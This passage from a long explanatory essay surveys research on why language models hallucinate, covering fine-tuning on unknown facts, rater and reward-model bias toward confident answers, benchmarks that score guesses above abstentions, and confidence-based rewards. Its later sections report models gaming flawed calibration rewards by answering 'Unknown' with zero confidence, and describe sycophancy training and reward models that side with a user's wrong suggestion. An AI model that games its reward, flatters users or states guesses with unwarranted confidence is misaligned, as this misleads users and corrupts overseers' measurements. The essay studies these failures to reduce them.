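2. They don't know which of the facts in those answers the model already has.
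3. If the model has the fact, training links the question to that knowledge, as intended.
4. If it doesn't, the model can memorize this one answer, which won't help with other questions, or it can learn to produce something that looks like an answer.
5. Developers want the model to generalize from its examples, and in this case generalizing means making things up.

Gao made a similar argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). He pointed out that a model becomes overconfident if it learns to imitate people with more knowledge than it has, and underconfident if they have less. Goldberg applies this to developers who train their own models on ChatGPT's answers. Such a model may learn to make up answers when only ChatGPT had learned the facts, and to say "I don't know" about facts it has learned but ChatGPT hadn't.

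Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that training also changes what a model knows. If the model learns the physicist's date of birth from the sample, it isn't guessing when it states the date. Pretraining adds facts in much the same way.

### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and first sampled 170 answers to each from the pretrained model. If none of the 170 was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers that differed in how well the model knew the facts, and tested each copy on new questions. The table gives accuracy at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the examples:

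| Facts in the training examples | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Model's top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Much of the damage was to facts the model had known well. On questions it had reliably answered before training, the copy trained on unknown facts scored 95.6% at its best and 55.8% after 50 passes.

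The timing answers the readers' objection, at least in part. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so at the best point it had picked up few of them and they had done little harm. It did learn them eventually, but its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to this:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. The harm also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set, such as who founded a company when the training questions were about where places are.

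The researchers also took a set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced those answers with "I don't know". After 50 passes, these were the results per 100 test questions:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 34 | 21 | 44 |

The change prevented about 40 wrong answers, but also about five right ones. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 at Meta took such findings into account and matched their training examples to what the model had already learned.

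### Imitation or forgetting

A model could lose accuracy in this experiment without learning to guess, because learning new facts might make it worse at recalling old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with small open models. Accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 15 points, but the researchers doubt that imitation was the main cause.

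Researchers tested whether learning new facts gives a model a habit of answering without knowledge. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model was learning such a habit, both kinds should have done similar harm. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but never by more than 4 with codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, the loss grew from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the invented names became more like real ones. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there too.

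This is strong evidence about forgetting, but Schulman's argument is mostly about questions the model could never answer, where it has to either guess or admit that it doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models only on questions the models had answered correctly before training, and every training example had an answer. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether examples teach a model to guess about the chemist. Other work suggests that they do. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way their training examples responded to unfamiliar facts.

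The forgetting was also milder with ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on 15,000 general instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below where it had started. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions removed most of the loss, and in this test the model finished 3.1 points above where it had started.

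### Long answers

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on long answers. They took about 3,500 requests with answers written by volunteers and split each answer into claims. For every claim that depended on stored knowledge, they wrote five questions and had the pretrained model, Qwen 3 4B, answer each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a right answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. By this test, the model didn't know roughly a fifth of the claims.

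They then built three training sets with the same requests, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in the share of known facts in the answers. Each trained model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared them with Wikipedia:

| Known facts in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
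| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The most telling result is how often each model refused. All three were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known facts refused often. The other two, which were also trained on answers full of facts unknown to them, attempted nearly every biography. Kaplan's interference could make a model worse at recalling facts, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would stop refusing.

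The supported share leaves out refusals, so part of its rise comes from the model refusing to answer about difficult people. Becker and colleagues found that a similar model refused almost only where a model trained on the original answers hallucinated. The training answers with more known facts were also somewhat longer, which the researchers couldn't avoid because unknown claims were rarer. There was no difference between 50% and 0%, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown facts the way it did for short answers.

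The model trained on answers rewritten to remove unknown facts gave about half as many supported claims in its biographies as the one trained on the originals. In an instruction-following test, it also refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for creative writing, where there was little to get wrong. Training on answers the pretrained model had written itself didn't help, probably because those answers contained its own false claims.

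### From one choice to a trained assistant

Ratings could correct a habit of guessing, because a rater who catches an invented birth date can give the answer a lower rating. Goldberg argues that a model will therefore learn to rely on its own knowledge or to abstain. The argument depends on raters catching the invention, but they may lack the information to verify a statement, according to a report on Schulman's lecture by the technology news site The Decoder.

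Suppose raters compare two biographies of the chemist, one with her exact birth date and one with only the decade, and can't find her in any reference work. If 60% of them choose the exact date because it looks better researched, the reward model learns to score it higher. Reward models usually treat the difference between two scores as a measure of how often people would choose one answer over the other:

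P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. A 60% preference corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

When developers train the assistant on these scores, they add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard result for where this training leads if it runs to its optimum:

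π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The starting model gives answer y to request x with probability π_ref, the trained one with probability π*, and β is the strength of the penalty. With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the exact date by 1.5^(1/β). If the starting model gives the exact date in 20% of its biographies, the trained model does so at these rates:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Biographies with an exact date |
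|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The assistant now acts nearly every time on a preference that 40% of raters didn't share, yet the date is no more likely to be right than before. In practice, developers may stop training well before the optimum. They can also make the penalty stronger, but that limits what the model learns from good ratings too.

The way developers record people's choices can exaggerate this preference further. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training method gives the same label to an answer that 51% of people prefer and one that 99% prefer. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly complains that a ranking shows which answer is better but not how much better or more correct it is.

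A small share of careful raters would be enough to reverse the preference in this example. Suppose a share c of the raters can look the date up, and choose it only if it is right, which happens 5% of the time. The exact date then wins with probability 0.6(1 − c) + 0.05c, which falls below one half once c exceeds about 18%. Checking would favour including a detail that is more likely to be right, such as the university, which has a 0.80 chance.

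### What raters choose

Real raters seem to favour confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that people who compare answers for training are biased against expressions of uncertainty, and Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. The second finding held both when the researchers made the text more assertive and when they measured how assertive it already was. Raters therefore like the tone of an assertive guess and are less likely to notice if it is wrong. Mitchell's Stanford dissertation similarly reports that raters often choose a more eloquent answer over a more factual one.

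Some raters favour detail because they are instructed to. Goren and colleagues note that guides for rating conversation, including those for Google's chatbot LaMDA in 2022, have treated specific replies as better. The aim was to make conversations more engaging. "I like that band's second album" is a better reply than "I like music", and asking for that kind of detail carries little risk. But raters who applied the same instruction to the chemist's biography would favour the exact date. Goren and colleagues also cite factual tests in which both human and model judges are instructed to favour more specific answers.

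### Current reward models

Reward models have improved a good deal since 2023, but they still penalize expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a widely used ranking. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some right and wrong answers to questions on general knowledge and mathematics. A good reward model should score a direct right answer highest and a direct wrong answer lowest, with the hedged versions in between. All five tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average.

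Raters can reasonably prefer a direct right answer to a hedged one, since the hedge makes a useful answer less clear. But the penalty for hedging is large enough that a direct wrong answer scores higher than a hedged right one. An assistant trained on such scores could gain more by dropping the hedge than by finding the right answer.

Stated confidence has a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when Leng and colleagues (2024) added confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to otherwise identical answers, reward models gave higher scores to answers with higher ratings. Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it got right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for the worst.

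The reward models evidently have some of the information they need to judge when hedging is appropriate. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions they got right and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. This suggests much of the penalty for hedging is a response to the wording itself. However, these were short answers to questions with known solutions, and one hedge among the forty claims of a biography could affect the score much less.

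The evidence on length is more mixed. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that assistants trained on reward scores write longer answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for this bias by having a model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, was much more likely to pick the correct solution when it was long. Several newer ones were less likely to pick the correct solution when it was long, and sometimes chose a short wrong one instead. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected.

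A reward model that penalizes wordiness may still favour detail, because padding a solution is different from adding facts to a biography. But reward models don't always favour detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers, one of which had a superficial change. The models tended to favour the changed answer, and they matched people's judgements poorly when answers were vague or overly technical.

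Fixing one bias can also make another worse. Fein and colleagues warn that the features behind these biases are correlated with each other and with quality, so a correction may redirect a bias without removing it. The main claim of *Reward Bias Substitution* is the same. For example, an assistant that loses points for length could save words by cutting its hedges and keep the doubtful details.

### Training for flattery

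Raters may also reward agreement. Fein and colleagues tested their reward models on questions the models could answer correctly, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to sound sure of things it has good reason to doubt.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B. The training gave the model 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, took 1 away for contradicting it, and gave 0.2 for hedging. It added up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Sahoo then measured calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions:

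| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained for flattery | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The difference between 0.097 and 0.103 isn't the collapse that the paper's title describes. If flattery training had no effect on calibration, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 38% of the time. A simple adjustment, fitted on 200 questions, reduced the flattering model's error to 0.042, below the 0.060 that the original model reached with the same adjustment. Kadavath and colleagues had largely repaired calibration with a similarly simple adjustment.

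The training was short, and before it began the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled answers, so stronger training might have had more effect. The test also measures only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it would miss a model that had learned to sound more certain while those probabilities stayed the same. Rewarding confident words would most directly train that behaviour.

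### When ratings reduce hallucination

Early evidence on whether ratings reduce or increase hallucination was disputed. A reader of Goldberg's post pointed to results for InstructGPT, an assistant OpenAI described in 2022. Models trained only on examples hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and the models that had also learned from ratings, the opposite of what Schulman's argument predicts. Another reader replied that the advantage over the rating-trained models held only for the largest size, and that the rating-trained models did better in other respects, such as following explicit constraints.

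A more recent model shows a clear improvement. The developers of OLMo 3 released versions of it after each stage of post-training, and Becker and colleagues had each version write the same 500 biographies:

| Version | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
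| After training with automatic checks | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

The preference stage made the model refuse far more often, yet the model also gave more supported claims in total. The biographies it wrote became more detailed, with about 38 checkable claims each instead of 31, probably partly because the remaining subjects were better known. On a second test, with a wider range of topics and few refusals, the supported share hardly changed (77.9%, 76.6% and 78.5%). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from declining to write about obscure people. The model still stated many unsupported details in the answers it gave.

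These results show that training on preferences can teach a model to hold back, but they don't show which preferences have this effect. Rewards based on fact-checking can also help, as Chen and colleagues found.

People don't always prefer the more detailed answer. Goren and colleagues asked people and model judges to compare ordinary long answers with versions that replaced doubtful claims with less specific ones. Both groups generally preferred the less specific versions, though the strength of the preference depended on which model had written the answers. Developers can therefore influence how much raters favour exact dates, through the instructions they write and the time and sources they give raters for checking.

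## How grading answers right or wrong rewards guessing

A human rater may not notice a wrong birth date, but a grader with an answer key should, so confident errors lose the advantage they have with raters. A model can still gain by guessing, because most tests give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know".

Under binary grading, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A model with a chance p of being right earns an average of p points by guessing and none by abstaining, so abstaining never has a higher average score. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a strictly higher one. If a question has a finite number of plausible answers and at least one is right, their chances of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, and as OpenAI points out, it also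 covers models that search the web, which still gain by guessing when a search finds nothing.

### When a penalty makes guessing a mistake

A test can discourage guessing by taking L points off for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). This value is the confidence threshold, above which answering has a better expected score than abstaining.

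Suppose a question asks for the day and month of someone's birth and the model has no information, so p is 1/365. Abstaining scores 0. With L = 0, the threshold is 0 and a guess scores 1/365 of a point on average. With L = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and a guess scores 1/365 − 364/365 on average, or about −0.995. Abstaining is the better choice whenever the penalty is above 1/364 of a point.

Larger penalties also rule out better-informed guesses. If a test asked for each fact about the chemist in a separate question, answering would have these expected scores:

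| Fact (chance of being right) | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession (0.95) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Birth decade (0.90) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| University (0.80) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Adviser (0.50) | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| Exact birth date (0.05) | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint from OpenAI misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds.)

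A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores 0.75, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.75. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties or credits. The instructions include the scoring rule, so students can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

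### How ten influential benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks grade answers. They took eight from two collections, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench (2,294 programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions).

| Benchmarks | What earns the point | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
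| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the known one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or giving an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | Code that passes the tests | None |
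| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts. Several of the benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an answer is correct. These judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so even a wrong guess can earn the point.

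Ten benchmarks picked for their influence in mid-2025 can't show what share of all tests reward guessing. Some tests don't reward it, such as one on social bias in the full HELM collection, where the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. But the ten include tests that Google and OpenAI reported on when they released models, so they probably affect developers more than the average test does. OpenAI quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index report as finding that benchmarks designed to measure hallucination "have struggled to gain traction".

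Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error. According to Kalai and colleagues, this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

### A check that halves errors and lowers accuracy

SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, shows how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave its 4,326 questions to two small OpenAI models, first as they stand and then with instructions to make a best guess:

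| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy, so o4-mini led on the plain questions because it answered more often. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9.

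The main experiment tested whether developers who judge models by accuracy would want to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. It used four much stronger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check. A model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". Subtracting the scores with a penalty of 1 from the accuracies gives the error rates:

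| Model | Right, without and with check | Wrong, without and with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the four models. It also lowered accuracy for all four, because a model can give the right answer and then fail to repeat it. A developer choosing between two versions of Gemini 3 Pro by accuracy would keep the one with three times as many errors.

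The researchers then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule added to each question. They call such questions "open rubric", as opposed to "closed rubric" questions that leave the scoring unstated. One version said that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The others stated how much credit abstaining would earn, at levels equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Average scores per question for the first two settings were:

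| Model | No penalty, without and with check | Penalty of 1, without and with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check now raised every score, and it also helped with penalties of 3 and 9. But in the no-penalty column, the instructions rule out abstaining, so the model compares its two answers and picks the better one. The small gains there show that a second attempt is useful, but they don't show that abstaining helps when errors carry no penalty.

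With a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the questions didn't mention the penalty. For example, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The penalty is therefore enough to reward caution, and stating it lets the model adjust. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the penalty was hidden and 0.22 when the question stated it. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted in the other direction when the question asked for a best guess. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so a good part of its apparent gap to GPT-5 came from declining to answer.

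### How a score changes a model

The most direct use of a benchmark score is as a training reward. Developers commonly train reasoning models on questions with known answers, giving 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then earns the same 1 as a well-founded answer, and an abstention earns the same 0 as an error.

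Suppose a model answers a question about the chemist's birth date twenty times during training. Ten answers name a date, one of them correctly, and ten say "I don't know". The average reward is 0.05. A common training method, which Damani and colleagues also use, makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. The correct date therefore becomes more probable, and each "I don't know" is discouraged as much as each wrong date. Naming a date has an average reward of 0.1 and saying "I don't know" has a reward of 0, so over many such questions the model learns to name a date.

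Developers also run benchmarks on many versions of a model and use the scores to choose training data, methods and the version to release. OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but that scoreboards based only on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. This can happen even if no individual answer earns a reward, because versions that guess more score higher and developers keep them.

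The evidence for this second route is weaker. The SimpleQA experiment shows which version a given score would favour, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected a cautious version because of its accuracy. Developers also look at other numbers. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra included a hallucination rate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

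### Rewarding stated confidence

A reward can give a model a reason to report its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer along with its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, and use this reward:

R = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer scores only 0.19, but a wrong one scores −0.01.

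If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero when q equals p, so the model earns the most reward by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

Under this reward, a model still scores slightly higher by guessing than by abstaining. If the chemist's birth date has a 0.05 chance of being right, stating it with a confidence of 0.05 earns 0.0025 on average. Saying "I don't know" with a confidence of 0 counts as a wrong answer and earns 0. But the reward now encourages the model to add that the date is very probably wrong.

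The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of them, they had removed at least one of the paragraphs the model needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| Training reward | Accuracy (similar, other) | Calibration error (similar, other) | AUROC (similar, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
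| No extra training | 39.7%, 53.3% | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Right or wrong, plus confidence | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.03, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.68 |

The confidence reward greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Training only on whether answers were right or wrong improved calibration on similar questions, probably because the model stayed highly confident while getting many more answers right, but made it worse on the other sets. After this training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, though the training had never asked it to state any. An AUROC of 0.69 is a clear improvement, but the model would still give many wrong answers with more confidence than right ones.

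### Rewards that a model can game

Small changes to this formula can reward a model for giving up. Tan and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and a Singapore research agency studied this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). They consider a general reward that is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence.

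Suppose a developer doubles the confidence term to put more weight on calibration. Even with honest confidence, the expected reward for an answer is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p, the chance of being right, is below 0.5. A model can avoid a negative reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The reward is then 0 and the calibration is perfect, even though the answer is useless. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw when p is below about 0.65.

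Tan and colleagues prove that a reward doesn't encourage this if two conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c, and this value is never positive
- f is at least as large as g when the confidence is close to 0

The equation in the first condition ensures that a model scores best on average when it states its true confidence. The second condition ensures that a right answer with almost no confidence scores at least as well as a wrong one. The doubled version meets the first condition but fails the second, because at a confidence of 0 a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

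They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, an even smaller model, on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs. Accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Formula of Damani and colleagues | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled confidence term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic confidence term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
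| Confidence term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. This is consistent with the model giving up when it was unlikely to be right. It answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. The doubled term had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems, but on a harder set, accuracy on even the easiest problems fell from 53% to zero. A flawed reward therefore doesn't always cause gaming, and it is hard to predict when it will.

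Whether answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 counts as gaming depends on what developers want. Tan and colleagues count it as a wrong answer. For a user who would otherwise get an invented fact, it is an honest abstention. The doubled term also sets the same 0.5 threshold as a penalty of 1. But on the harder mathematics problems, the model gave up on thousands of questions it could have learned to answer. The researchers leave open whether a model should abstain when information is missing or speculate with very low confidence.

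Stated confidence is also mathematically connected to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. If a model gets the same question under every threshold t between 0 and 1, stating a confidence of 0.7 amounts to answering whenever t is below 0.7 and abstaining otherwise. Averaging the resulting scores with weight 2(1 − t), which gives low thresholds more influence, produces exactly Damani and colleagues' formula.

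### Current results on AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Its main score, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Only three models scored above zero at launch, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

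The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out all the questions the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. It means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. The launch results in the paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) show how much this matters. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions a model didn't get right gives the last two columns:

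| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku knew far less than GPT-5 but had a better net score, because it abstained more often.

The current version has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier results. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% right and a net score of 67. It must therefore get about 12% of all questions wrong. That makes its hallucination rate about 57%, which means that when it doesn't give the right answer, it answers wrongly more often than it holds back.

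Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A low rate requires little knowledge, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10, for a rate of 10/20, or 50%. If an improved version correctly answers five of the skipped questions and makes no new errors, the rate rises to 10/15, or 67%. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the benchmark's contribution to the model's index score falls from 10.5 points to about 10.2. The net score doesn't have this flaw, and rises from 70 to 75.

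Even so, including the rate in a main index is close to Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to change the scores developers already care about. Other parts of the index, such as a revised Humanity's Last Exam, still count only right answers.

On the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, so it almost always answered when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for Astra in its launch post and soon revised it to 2%, according to Fortune. The 51% and 2% figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, so hallucination rates from different sources should appear with their definitions.

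### What penalties leave unsolved

Users who ask for the chemist's biography don't state a penalty for wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions with unstated scoring are closer to real use. They defend stated penalties because a single model can then be the best at every confidence threshold, whereas with unstated penalties, developers would have to agree on how bad an error is. The severity of an error depends on the situation, since a wrong elevator capacity is much more dangerous than a wrong acronym. A stated penalty tests whether a model can follow a threshold, but not whether it can choose a sensible one. Developers could set a default threshold in the hidden instructions that many chatbots receive before a conversation. The SimpleQA experiment didn't train any model, so it can't show whether training with stated penalties would make a model more careful when the user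 states none.

Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves too few categories. Sometimes the best answer is a decade such as "the 1920s", a hedged date or a question about which chemist the user means. OpenAI calls its own scheme a "false trichotomy", though it argues that three options are better than two. AA-Omniscience adds a grade for partial answers and doesn't count them as hallucinations. The problem is larger in a biography, because one answer contains dozens of claims that each need a score.

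A penalty also doesn't help a model identify which of its answers are wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero without the check at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Even with the penalty stated, they overestimated their chances of being right. The check helped because comparing two answers provided information about the model's reliability that the rule alone didn't.

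OpenAI replies that a model can need less ability to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that can read some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The results for GPT-5-mini partly support this. Only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when instructed to guess were right, compared with 43% of those it gave when free to decline. It evidently had a useful signal about which questions to skip, though more than half of the answers it gave when free to decline were still wrong. Accuracy scoring gave it no credit for using that signal.

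## Where hedging comes from and when it is informative

The word "probably" can help someone reading a language model's biography of a chemist, even if it makes no difference to a grader who marks answers only right or wrong. If the model uses it for details it is guessing, such as her adviser and exact birth date, the reader knows what to check first. If the model hedges the wrong claims, the reader may end up checking facts that were correct.

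### Four ways to sound unsure

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.50 to Professor A as the chemist's adviser and 0.30 to Professor B, with the rest spread over other names. It could express its doubt in several ways:

- a hedge on one claim: "Her adviser may have been Professor A."
- a blanket disclaimer: "I can make mistakes, so please check important details."
- deliberate vagueness: "She trained under a leading figure in her field."
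- a both-sides answer: "Some sources name Professor A and others Professor B."

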